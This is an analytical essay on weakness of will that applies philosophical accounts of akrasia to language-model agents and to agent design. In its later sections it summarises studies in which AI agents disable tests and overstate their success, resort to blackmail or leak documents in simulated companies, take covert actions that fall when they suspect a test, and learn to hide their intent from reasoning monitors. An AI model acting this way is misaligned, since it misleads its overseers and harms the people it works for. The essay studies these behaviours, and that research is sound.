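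Kevin Dorst raises a similar objection about belief. He argues that someone like Berto has to expect rational bets to lose money, because Berto believes the argument is invalid but thinks it would be rational to bet that it is valid. Christensen replies that Berto has no reason to make that bet. Berto will bet that the argument is invalid, because that is what he believes, and he expects to win.

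### What supports the requirement?

Broome thinks that rationality is a matter of having a coherent mind, and that this involves enkrasia, among other things. He does not try to derive this requirement from anything like a financial loss. He also points out that people have traditionally regarded incontinence as irrational, but this gives Arpaly little reason to agree, since she is challenging that tradition. Andrew Reisner argues that the principle, in its classic form, may not be a requirement of rationality.

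Even if rationality requires us to be coherent, we can still ask whether we have any *reason* to be. Broome observes that fashion requires men not to wear bell-bottoms, but it does not follow that a man has a reason not to wear them. He argues that reasons and rationality can conflict. If a demon will destroy the world unless you hold contradictory beliefs, you have an excellent reason to hold them, but you will not be fully rational if you do. Similarly, a demon who rewarded incontinence would give you a reason to act against your own judgment, but you would not be fully rational if you did.

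Errol Lord and Benjamin Kiesewetter hold that being rational means responding correctly to the reasons available to you. On their view, a combination of attitudes is irrational if it guarantees that you have failed to do this somewhere. This fits Emily's case quite well. If she believes she ought to stay but intends to leave, either her belief or her intention must be mistaken, and here it is the belief. But Broome would say that the demon's victim responds correctly to his reasons and is still irrational.

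Messerli and colleagues prefer an account on which a set of attitudes is irrational if they cannot all succeed. Sam judges that he ought to abstain, does not intend to, and believes that he will abstain only if he intends to. They say that if this belief is true, his judgment fails because he won't abstain, and if it is false, the belief fails. This assumes that a judgment about what one ought to do fails if one doesn't act on it. But Sam's judgment may be true even while he drinks, in which case his drinking seems to be Sam's failure rather than a failure of the judgment.

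A simpler explanation builds on Bratman's point that people deliberate about what is best in order to settle what to do. Reconsidering her doctorate would have been pointless if Emily's conclusion had no effect on what she then intended. So when she quits while still believing that she ought to stay, something has gone wrong, even if we are glad that she quit. The fault could lie in her reasoning as easily as in her decision, which supports the wide-scope rule. This explanation does not show that the fault is always serious.

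Sam can't defend himself the way Arpaly defends Emily. Emily had wrongly discounted good reasons for quitting. Sam has already taken his low mood and the pleasure of the wine into account, so unless he weighed them badly, his reasons support abstaining, as he judged.

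## Whether language-model agents act on their stated judgments

Researchers can ask a language model, a system trained to produce text, which of several actions would be best. Developers can also run it as an agent by connecting it to tools such as a code editor or an email account and carrying out the actions it selects. Its answers and actions sometimes differ. A judgment–action gap is a measured mismatch between the option an artificial agent evaluates as better and the option it selects. Studies of such gaps use words like "judge" and "prefer" to describe a model's outputs, but this wording doesn't settle whether a model ever acts against its judgment the way Sam does.

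### Answering "block" and preferring the call

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B in a simulated workplace. All three models have public weights, so outsiders can examine and alter their internal workings. Each scenario contained a user's request, some facts, and a list of tools. In one version, the model had to say whether to allow or block a particular tool call, and in the other it had to choose the next call from several candidates.

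The main test used 60 scenarios in which a call would work but would break a stated policy, for example about consent, code review or who may receive data. A model counted as preferring the forbidden call if the call's text scored better than the alternatives, based on the probability the model assigned to each. Qwen correctly answered "block" but still preferred the forbidden call in 16 scenarios, Mistral in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

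Perhaps a model loses the information that a call is forbidden when it has to choose instead of judge. To check, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize forbidden calls from a model's internal state while the model was judging. They then applied the probe, without retraining it, to the model's internal state while the model was choosing. They removed the words "allow" and "block" from the scenarios and tested the probe on kinds of scenario that were not in its training data.

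The probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly picked forbidden case above a randomly picked permitted one, was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. Guessing would score 0.5. These scores come from the best-performing layer of each network, so they are somewhat inflated, but they make it unlikely that the information disappears.

Because a model can contain information without using it, Chen and colleagues looked for two directions in each model's internal state: a *judgment direction*, which pushes its answer towards "block", and an *action direction*, which pushes its choice away from the forbidden call. They added each one, at the same strength, to the model's state just before it chose. The judgment direction moved the choice only 2.1% as much as the action direction in Qwen, 3.6% as much in Gemma and 1.0% as much in Mistral. These percentages measure only the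 size of the shift, and in Gemma the judgment direction moved the choice slightly towards the forbidden call.

Chen and colleagues constructed the action direction to move choices, so it was bound to do better in this comparison. The judgment direction's small effect on choices is more informative, because that direction strongly moves judgments. In a further test, the model gave the verdict "block" and then made its choice in the same text. Pushing the model's state further towards "block" just before the verdict affected the later choice no more reliably than a random push of the same size.

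However, changing the *written* verdict did change what Mistral chose. Chen and colleagues took pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the policy allowed the call, and swapped the model's internal states between them just before it gave its verdict. In 10 of 120 swaps, Mistral's verdict flipped, and its later choice shifted strongly toward the new verdict. When the verdict stayed the same, the choice hardly changed. Ten cases is a small sample, and the swaps flipped only one verdict in Qwen and none in Gemma. But when the researchers wrote the verdict into the prompt, all three models favored the forbidden call less after "block" than after "allow".

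These models' choices thus seem to depend much more on a verdict they can read than on the internal state that would produce one. Aristotle's incontinent people similarly have knowledge they are not using. In the main test, the models chose without writing a verdict first, so they may not have been making any judgment at that moment.

### Beliefs, values and moves in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler task. The model gpt-oss-20b was given a small text maze and had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal by moving left, right, up or down. Okcu and colleagues analyzed 3,194 of its decisions. They used probes to estimate where the model "believed" it was, and inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it tended to make.

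The belief–action gap is the expected value of the best move minus the expected value of the move the model made, both calculated from the model's estimated beliefs. Suppose the probe finds a 0.8 probability that the model believes it is in a cell where moving up leads to a position worth 2, and a 0.2 probability that it believes it is in one where moving up leads to a position worth 0. Moving left leads to a position worth 1 in either case. The expected value of moving up is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so if the model moves left, the gap is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6.

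The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The probe located the model less precisely after reasoning, so a clearer internal representation of its position does not seem to explain the smaller gap.

Because the values come from the model's own moves, this gap measures how far a move departs from the model's general pattern of choice. It doesn't show that the model judged another move better, for the same reason that a preference defined by choice can't show what Sam judged best. The values were also rough, predicting 29% of moves in new positions before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Errors in these estimates may account for some of the gap and some of the improvement.

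Three of the model's mistakes are closer to acting against a stated judgment. Each time, it moved into a wall, although it correctly reported in a separate run that the way was blocked. But Okcu and colleagues offer these cases only as illustrations.

Written text had a large effect on decisions here too. When the researchers gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 60–67% to the move that reasoning had led to, and only 13–17% to its own original move. Pushing its internal state towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push did.

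### Choosing under pressure

Unlike the two experiments above, *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offered the model something like a temptation. It used 248 scenarios in which breaking a norm brings some advantage. In one, Dana works in a hospital office. The average wait in the emergency room was 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus if the average is below 30, and Dana's job depends on the bonus. She can enter the true figure, enter 29, or ask for an extension. When asked what Dana should do, the model OLMo-3-7B consistently chose the true figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

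Reblitz-Richardson then looked at the scenarios in which the model's choices suggested that the pressure had some effect. In 19% of these, the model usually took the option it had judged wrong. When the incentive was removed from the same scenarios, it still did so in 10%. The difference is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval extends down to zero. On a more sensitive measure, based on the probability of each answer, the effect of pressure was small but clearly above zero.

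The mismatch that remains without pressure may come partly from the experiment's design, which let the model reason before it judged but required it to act by giving a single letter. When Reblitz-Richardson required a single letter for both the judgment and the action and used a larger set of 586 scenarios, pressure widened the gap by about 2 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 3 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Three other models showed no detectable effect across the whole set. One of them, Tulu 3, started from the same pretrained network as Meta's model, so whether pressure widens the gap depends partly on a model's later training.

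Asking the models to reason about the stakes before acting made OLMo-3 about 28% less likely to take the wrong option, and Llama-3.1 about 70% less likely, compared with giving them an equally long task that involved no evaluation.

But reasoning made gpt-oss-20b less likely to protect people in another 264 scenarios, where following a written approval procedure would let someone else come to harm. Among the scenarios that could be scored, it broke the procedure to prevent the harm in 54% when it had to answer immediately and in 25% after reasoning. When the model was asked separately for its judgment, its answer mostly matched its choices after reasoning. Its immediate choices to protect people resemble Huck Finn's because they were often better than the judgment they went against.

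### Working out the right option and choosing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma2 models on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average payouts. A greedy player, who always presses the button with the highest average so far, may never discover a better one. A standard rule avoids this by adding to each button's average a bonus that shrinks as the player tries that button more often, then choosing the highest total. If red has averaged 0.5 and has a bonus of 0.2, while blue has averaged 0.4 over fewer tries and has a bonus of 0.6, the rule favors blue, by 1.0 to 0.7, but a greedy player presses red.

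The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even then, 64% of their choices were greedy. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three buttons and smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B rarely reasoned correctly, and when it did, it pressed the right button 41.6% of the time, only somewhat more often than it would have by guessing. A version trained to read research papers reached 50.3%.

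Models may sometimes fail in this way because they are unable to do what they judge best. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the best policy is sometimes random, such as choosing red 70% of the time and blue 30%, and that models struggle to match the right proportions even when they know them. But this difficulty doesn't explain why a model fails to press the one button with the highest score.

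A more basic problem with the three-button test is that the prompt supplied the rule, so a model can calculate that the rule favors blue without judging that blue is the better choice. Similarly, Hare's guest can say what good manners require without intending to leave.

*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares models' judgments about whether they need a tool with whether they call it. On tasks that all required a tool, one version of Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly 43 percentage points more often than it judged wrongly but acted correctly. For a version that reasons first, the difference was 2 points. Judging that a task needs a tool is closer to judging what to do, but it is still a claim about the task.

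Larger commercial models also show gaps between judgment and action. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Each week, the model had to submit an order with a written explanation of what it thought was happening. The models identified 84–88% of hidden problems, such as congested ports and failing suppliers, usually within a week. In the simulations with long-lasting problems, they still ran out of stock in 34–43% of the weeks they had diagnosed correctly.

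These shortages don't prove that the models ignored their own diagnoses. Goods sent by sea took three weeks to arrive, and the problems that were easiest to notice were also the most severe. The two models that ran out least often in the weeks they had diagnosed had the worst overall results, apparently because they spent too much on avoiding shortages. A manager who notices that a port is congested and then orders the wrong amount may not know how much to order. *STOCKTAKE* records what the models believed about the port, but not which order they thought best.

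Two other findings may also fall short of showing that models act against their own best judgment. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models in strategic games earn less than they would if they responded optimally to their stated beliefs, but they may have been unable to work out the best response. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, reports that in 3.1–9.1% of items a model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but left it out of its decision. Often the model had listed several acceptable treatments and then asked for more information, so it had mentioned the right one without judging it best.

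### Coding agents that keep editing

Coding agents provide evidence from longer tasks, in which an agent comments on its work as it goes. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) studied refactoring, the reorganizing of code without changing what it does. They gave five models 60 Java programs that were already in good shape. A simulated developer asked for further refactoring ten times, without suggesting what to change. Most of the improvement in code quality came after the first request, but the agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

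Agents sometimes edited code in the same turn in which they said no change was needed. Claude Opus 4.8 made an edit in 24.3% of the turns in which it said this about short programs, and in 71.7% of the turns in which it said this about larger student projects. On the short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an edit in 36.0% of such turns and GPT-5.5 in 4.0%.

These figures come from a keyword search, which Jiang and colleagues tested by checking whether it picked out turns without edits. It found 430 of the 454 such turns, but only 72% of the turns it flagged had no edits, so it must also have flagged about 167 turns with edits. The researchers count those turns as errors when they assess the search and as contradictions when they assess the agents. Some may be neither, because an agent can tidy one method and then write that the code needs no further work without contradicting itself.

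Agents also resumed editing after stopping. On the short programs, Opus 4.8 first left the code alone after about three requests on average, earlier than any other model. As the requests continued, it went on to change nearly seven times as many lines as the original program contained. It may have changed its mind, or it may have treated the developer's wishes as a reason to edit code that was already good. In either case, it need not have acted against an all-things-considered judgment, because "this code needs no changes" is a judgment about the code that leaves out the developer's wishes.

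*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions for the research organization Transluce. The study used a language model with a detailed scoring guide to look for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work without permission. Of the sessions in a public collection, 1.8% contained severe overstatement and 1.9% contained severe evasion of checks. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%.

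In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing one. This was misleading, but nothing in that reasoning suggests that the agent judged it better to be honest. Other agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then did it anyway. These cases look much more like Sam's, but we can't infer how often they occur from the 1.9% figure, because it covers all severe evasion of checks.

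### Is any of this incontinence?

Agolli asks a similar question about belief. Suppose an AI agent concludes that a piece of software has a security flaw, then accepts a reliable warning that investigations like its own usually go wrong, but still keeps its conclusion. Two conflicting sentences from the agent aren't enough to show incontinent belief. A model may write that the flaw exists and then, in response to a different prompt, that its analysis doesn't support that conclusion. It may also repeat a criticism without accepting it, or give up its conclusion when challenged, which would end the conflict.

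Agolli focuses on the role each state plays in the agent's continuing activity. The agent should use the belief as a premise in further reasoning and act on it. Its negative judgment should affect how the agent reports the conclusion and whether it asks for a check.

Applied to action, these points suggest three conditions for attributing incontinence to an AI agent, in addition to Davidson's requirements that it act intentionally and believe it has an alternative:

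- The judgment is the agent's own verdict on what would be better all things considered, not just a rule or opinion that it reports.
- The agent still holds the judgment when it acts.
- The mismatch is not an effect of two different prompts.

The table applies them to the main experiments and observations.

| Evidence | The agent's own overall verdict? | Held when acting? | More than an effect of two prompts? |
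|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing or blocking tool calls | Its own, but about whether to allow a call under a policy | Unclear; the information is present, but the model may not be judging | Not in the main test, which used two prompts |
| Moves in the grid world | No; the values come from its moves | Does not apply | The three reports about walls came from separate runs |
| Choices under pressure, such as Dana's | Yes, about what someone else should do | Unclear | Partly; removing the incentive helps to separate the two effects |
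| Bandit problems | Doubtful; it may only be applying a rule | Probably; it reasons just before choosing | Yes |
| Managing stock | No; it gives a diagnosis, not a verdict on the order | Yes, for the diagnosis | Yes |
| Repeated refactoring | Its own, but only about the code | Sometimes; it may make the statement after the edit | Yes, within one turn |
| Disabling tests in real sessions | Possibly | Apparently | Yes |

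Differences between prompts are a serious problem because models' answers vary even when nothing important in the prompt has changed. OLMo-3's judgment changed in 30% of scenarios when Reblitz-Richardson merely reworded the question. Reblitz-Richardson's paper also describes an earlier study in which nine models reversed 47.6% of their choices between a third-person question and a version in which they had to act. That study used one answer of each kind per dilemma, so chance probably accounts for some of the reversals.

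An agent that reasons that it shouldn't disable tests and then disables them comes closest to meeting all three conditions. But the agent may treat that judgment as one consideration among several and conclude that finishing the task matters more, in which case it would be acting on its overall judgment.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which Lynch and colleagues gave models harmless business goals, access to a simulated company's email, and then a conflict, such as a change in the company's direction. Some models resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential documents. According to Reblitz-Richardson, models in such tests have acknowledged in their reasoning that an action was unethical and then taken it anyway. This need not be incontinence, since someone can think that blackmail is wrong and still judge it the best option overall.

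It is also unclear how closely a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches a decision. In the grid world, gpt-oss-20b's favored move usually stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning, typically hundreds of words before it wrote down a decision. The model may therefore have, in effect, already chosen by the time it writes the sentence just before an action.

Agolli proposes two tests of whether an agent really has two conflicting states. Researchers would first change the evidence for the warning and check whether the agent's assessment changes while its conclusion stays the same. They would then alter the internal signal that sustains the conclusion and check whether only the conclusion changes. Passing both tests would suggest that the agent has two attitudes with separate grounds, rather than one that it expresses inconsistently. Agolli does not claim that research has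 shown any current system to have the structure this argument requires.

The experiments on tool calls provide about half of such a test for action. Pushing the judgment direction changes what a model judges and has very little effect on what it chooses, but pushing the action direction can also change the judgment, by amounts that vary between models and layers. Even a clean separation would not show that the model makes the judgment while it is choosing.

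A more direct experiment would have a model state, in a single run, which option is best overall, counting the user's wishes and the goal of its task, and then choose. Researchers could vary the reasons in the scenario to check that the verdict depends on them, then add an incentive to see whether the choice changes while the verdict stays the same. They would also need to ask for the verdict again after the choice, in case the verdict has changed. Finally, they would have to check that the model could act on its verdict, because a model that chooses the same option whatever verdict it has just given may be malfunctioning rather than incontinent.

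## Building agents whose choices follow their evaluations

Engineers decide how an artificial agent's evaluations of its options lead to a choice, so they can try to rule out incontinence by design. The most direct way is to give every option a score and have the agent take the highest-scoring one. Unless the program malfunctions, such an agent cannot choose a lower-scoring option.

### Taking the highest score

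In best-of-N sampling, a common technique for language models, a model writes several answers to the same request, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Suppose a user asks whether a medicine is safe with alcohol, and the reward model gives 0.9 to a confident yes, 0.7 to a careful warning and 0.2 to a refusal. The system returns the confident yes. If we asked the model that wrote the answers which was best, it might pick the warning. This mismatch can occur even though the system follows its scores exactly, because the reward model produces the scores and the other model states the verdict.

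*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), which tested how well models follow written specifications, found that best-of-N mainly improved aspects of answers other than safety, probably because the reward model gave more weight to content than to safety. Generating more answers does not fix this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that with more answers, it is more likely that one is very good, but also that one scores too high because of an error in the reward model.

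### One part evaluates and another selects

In actor–critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning techniques, one component (the critic) estimates how much reward to expect, and another (the actor) selects actions. During training, the critic's estimates gradually change what the actor tends to do, but the actor usually selects each action without using those estimates directly.

Suppose a delivery robot can go left or right around a warehouse. The actor goes left with probability *p*, which depends on one adjustable number θ:

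p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Left used to be faster, and training has raised *p* to 0.9. Then someone puts a shelf in the way, and the critic learns that going left is now worth 4 and going right is worth 6. A standard update changes θ by:

step size × p(1 − p) × (value of left − value of right)

With a step size of 0.5, the first change is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (4 − 6) = −0.09, which lowers *p* only from 0.90 to 0.89. The robot keeps favoring the left until the fourteenth update. Because *p*(1 − *p*) is small when *p* is close to 1, training corrects strong habits most slowly. If training stopped after ten updates, the robot would still go left about 70% of the time, even though the critic's estimate was higher for going right.

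The critic's estimate resembles an overall judgment, since it covers everything the robot's reward covers. But if the actor runs on its own, the robot isn't making that judgment when it turns left. Engineers could have the robot consult the critic before every move, which would bring back the first design. It would also expose the robot to the critic's mistakes, and critics tend to be least reliable about actions the actor seldom takes.

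### Keeping to an adopted plan

Engineers modeled belief–desire–intention software on Bratman's theory of plans and designed it so that earlier decisions limit later ones. The program stores its beliefs, its possible goals and the plans it has adopted. On each cycle it updates its beliefs and carries out the next step of a plan, usually without comparing all its options again.

Such a program needs a rule for when to reconsider. In 1991 Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described three:

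- A *blindly committed* agent keeps pursuing something until it believes it has achieved it.
- A *single-minded* agent also stops if it comes to believe that success is impossible.
- An *open-minded* agent stops once it has succeeded or no longer has the goal.

None of these agents drops a goal just because one way of reaching it fails. Klein and Marra (2020), in *From Oughts to Goals*, give the example of someone who plans to drive to a friend's house to repay a debt and finds the car has broken down. She would normally take the bus rather than leave the debt unpaid.

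How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how much time reconsidering takes and how much it saves. Suppose the delivery robot passes ten junctions and needs 6 seconds to replan at each, which adds a minute to every trip. Replanning saves 5 minutes when there is an obstacle ahead. If one trip in ten has an obstacle, replanning saves half a minute per trip on average, which is less than the minute it takes. If half of the trips have one, it saves two and a half minutes on average and is worth doing. In simulations that David Kinny and Georgeff published in 1991, "bold" agents, which seldom reconsidered, did better than "cautious" ones when the world changed slowly and worse when it changed fast.

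A robot that keeps to its route without re-evaluating it has no new judgment to act against. But if one part of the program calculates that another route is now better, and the commitment rule still forbids a switch, the robot acts against its current evaluation. Engineers can mostly avoid this by having the rule control when the robot re-evaluates its route, and letting the robot act on the result. Holton gives people similar advice about resolutions.

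### Defining the failure in logic

Some researchers have tried to define incontinence precisely enough for a machine to reason about it. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014) hold that only persons can suffer from akrasia in the full sense, and that robots can't be persons. They think a badly engineered robot could still have a purely "intellectual" version. Their example is a military robot that knows it ought not to execute prisoners in revenge but does so anyway.

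Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, set out eight conditions for an akratic action. Here *o* is what the agent ought to do and *f* is the forbidden action:

1. The agent believes that it ought to do *o*.
2. It desires to do *f*.
3. Doing *f* rules out doing *o*.
4. The agent knows this.
5. When it acts, its desire to do *f* overrides its belief that it ought to do *o*.
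6. It does *f*.
7. It does *f* because of the desire.
8. Later, it believes that it ought to have done *o* instead.

The eighth condition makes this definition stricter than Davidson's, which does not require any later belief. It means that a robot would not count as akratic if someone wiped its memory right after it acted. Thero, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, drops the condition in *Two Varieties of Akrasia* (2024). Thero also distinguishes "Greek" akrasia, in which desire disrupts the agent's belief or access to that belief, from "Augustinian" akrasia, in which the agent keeps the belief and acts against it. An engineer would need to know which kind a robot had, since better memory or attention might fix the first but not the second.

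The fifth condition is the most important and the hardest to apply to a machine. Bringsjord and Giancola treat overriding as purely mechanical, so anyone applying the condition to a particular robot has to specify which of its mechanisms counts as a desire and what counts as overriding.

In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) propose building an ethical layer into the robot's operating system that would have to approve every action, whichever module proposed it. In their example, one module obliges a medical robot to take care of a patient's needs. The patient needs money, the robot can get money only by selling drugs, and its designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module looks harmless when the robot checks it separately, but a theorem prover with all the information finds the contradiction.

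The layer needs correct rules and an accurate logical description of what each module does. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume such descriptions are available even for modules that use neural networks. Writing one for a large language model would be extremely difficult.

Klein and Marra work on the step from judgment to plan. They interpret the enkratic requirement as saying that if an agent believes she ought to do something, doing it is a goal in her plan. The trouble is that her goals must be jointly achievable, whereas the things she believes she ought to do may not be. Suppose a woman has 10 euros and believes that she ought to do three things, in this order of priority: repay Ann 10 euros, go to the movies with Barbara as promised, and call her mother. She can't afford both of the first two, which leaves two largest achievable sets:

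- repay Ann and call her mother
- go to the movies and call her mother

Klein and Marra's agent compares the sets by the most important item on which they differ, so she adopts the first, which includes repaying Ann. Under a stricter rule, she would adopt only what both sets contain, which is calling her mother. From her goal of repaying Ann, she also concludes that she ought not to go to the movies. If she finds another 10 euros, she no longer draws that conclusion, and going to the movies becomes a goal as well.

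Until then, she believes she ought to go to the movies but does not plan to, so the requirement has exceptions in this logic. Broome avoids these exceptions by assuming that the things a person ought to do are always consistent with each other. His assumption suits a final verdict, reached after the conflict is settled, while Klein and Marra's logic suits an agent whose duties come from several sources. Under either approach, a robot could satisfy the requirement and still fail to carry out its plan.

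### Training a model on written rules

Developers can't simply program such a logic into a language model, because training determines most of what the model does. In December 2024 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason from written safety rules before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the basic procedure. A strong reasoning model receives a request and the relevant rules, and writes its reasoning and an answer. Developers then train a model to produce that reasoning and answer when it sees only the request, so it has to recall the rules itself. Afterward, they train it further with reinforcement learning.

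According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), this method outperformed earlier ones. *Reasoning over Boundaries* reduced safety violations without further training by inserting the specification into a model's reasoning in three steps. The model first reasons about how to be helpful, then revises that reasoning to remove safety risks, and finally checks it against every rule before answering.

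Better answers do not prove that the model's reasoning controls what it does. Schoen and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason from rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or sabotaging a task, and its rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often wrote that it might be in a test, and it took covert actions more often when the researchers made it less aware of being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognizing tests rather than following the rules.

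There are other reasons to doubt that the rules fully determine a model's behavior. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) objects that this kind of training weights the rules and the analysis that follows them equally, so a model could learn to recite rules as much as to apply them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* attributes unsafe behavior to the base model, the network that developers started from. If that is right, the base model's tendencies can persist despite the new reasoning.

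Chen and colleagues, who measured the gap between "block" verdicts and tool calls, found that the internal features controlling a model's judgments only partly overlap with those controlling its actions. They conclude that making models better at recognizing unsafe actions may not be enough to prevent those actions. This is less of a problem for deliberative alignment, because a verdict written into the prompt did affect the choice in their experiments. But developers can't safely close the remaining gap by rewarding reasoning that looks good. Agolli cites evidence that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning eventually learns to hide its intent.

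### Should choice always follow evaluation?

An agent with a badly mistaken evaluation may do better by not acting on it, as Arpaly argued about people. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the *quantilizer*, a design that follows its scores only loosely. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It then sorts the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their base probabilities.

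This is meant to limit the harm if the scores leave something out. Picking from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of following the base distribution, or 100 times if the agent picks from the top hundredth.

Suppose a charity's software chooses among 100 fundraising plans that human fundraisers would be equally likely to use. Ninety plans score 5, nine score 20, and one scores 21. The plan that scores 21 misleads donors and does 50 units of harm, which the score doesn't include.

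| Rule | Average score | Average hidden harm | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 21 | 50 | −29 |
| Pick from the top 10% | 20.1 | 5 | 15.1 |
| Imitate the fundraisers | 6.51 | 0.5 | 6.01 |

The quantilizer gets nearly all the benefit and a tenth of the harm. It does badly if high-scoring plans also tend to cause hidden harm. If all ten top plans misled donors in this way, its average result would be 20.1 − 50 = −29.9, while imitating the fundraisers would still yield 6.51 − 5 = 1.51.

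*When to use quantilization* shows that the best rule depends on what we assume about the effects the score leaves out. If these hidden effects can only be harmful, and we know only that human choices do limited hidden harm on average, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If hidden harm has a fixed maximum for every action, choosing the highest-scoring action can be better. If hidden effects could be enormously good or bad, only imitating human choices gives any guarantee.

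The method also needs a base distribution we have reason to trust, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where one would come from. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If harm depends on a series of ten choices, and the agent picks from the top tenth each time, a harmful series can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that optimizing less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

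A quantilizer isn't incontinent just because it usually carries out one plan when another has a higher score. A score that may be wrong isn't an all-things-considered judgment. If an agent distrusts its scores and so judges it best to pick at random from the top tenth of plans, it follows its judgment when it picks that way. It would be incontinent if it made that judgment and then took the highest-scoring plan anyway.

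This defense of quantilizing applies only to an agent that can't estimate the hidden harm each plan might do and wants to limit how bad things could get. If the agent could estimate each plan's expected harm, it could subtract it from the plan's score, and picking at random would never do better on average than taking the plan with the highest adjusted score. An agent that had made these estimates, judged one plan best overall and still picked at random would be acting against its judgment. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes best-of-N selection more pessimistic without retraining the reward model, so choice still follows evaluation.

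Agolli raises a similar question about belief, asking whether an agent should give up every conclusion that its own self-assessment rejects. An agent might have 1,000 conclusions that a reliable evaluator has warned against, of which 100 rest on sound reasoning. Guided by an internal signal, it keeps 95 of the sound ones and 45 of the others, for a score of 95 − 45 = 50. Its self-assessment cannot use this signal, but is right about 920 of the 1,000. If the self-assessment had a veto, the agent would also discard 57 sound conclusions and 44 unsound ones, and its score would fall to 38 − 1 = 37. Although the self-assessment is reliable in general, it would be wrong about most of the additional conclusions the agent discarded.

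Agolli recommends that such conflicts lead to further checking instead of automatic withdrawal. For actions, an agent whose choice conflicts with its verdict could pause and ask a person, at least when waiting does little harm. Training the agent to make its choices and verdicts agree would be riskier, because it could learn to approve of whatever it was already going to do.

### Learning goals from people who give in

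Many artificial agents get their evaluations from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes what people do and infers what they value, often assuming that they choose the best option apart from random errors. With that assumption, a system that watched Sam drink every night would infer that he values wine more than a clear head, and might order more wine for him.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, 2016) describes a system that calculates which combinations of values, beliefs and present bias best explain a person's behavior. In one example, someone looking for a place to eat walks toward a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way. Another branch of the donut shop was closer to the starting point. Someone who had wanted donuts all along would have gone there, so the route suggests that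 the person was heading for the café and gave in to temptation.

Suppose the system starts by giving these two explanations equal probability. In its model, a donut lover would end up at the farther branch 5% of the time, and a naive present-biased person who prefers the café would do so 60% of the time. After the system observes the walk, the probability of the second explanation rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%. A sophisticated person with the same bias might take a longer route that avoids the donut shop. When Evans and colleagues showed people similar choices, the participants also explained them by systematic departures from the best course.

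Like other models of present bias, this one does not show whether the walker still judged the café better while buying the donut. It also works only because Evans and colleagues specified in advance which biases to consider. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe behavior as the product of a *reward*, which is what the person values, and a *planner*, which turns values into actions. For any behavior and any reward, some planner connects the two. Sam's drinking fits all of these descriptions equally well:

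- He values drinking, and does what he values most.
- He values abstaining, and does the opposite of what he values.
- He values nothing, and simply drinks when there is wine.

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this does not help here, because descriptions like these are almost as simple as the simplest one that fits. A realistic account of Sam's values and particular weaknesses is probably more complicated. More observation can't solve the problem. Listening to Sam can't either, unless we assume something about how his words relate to his judgment.

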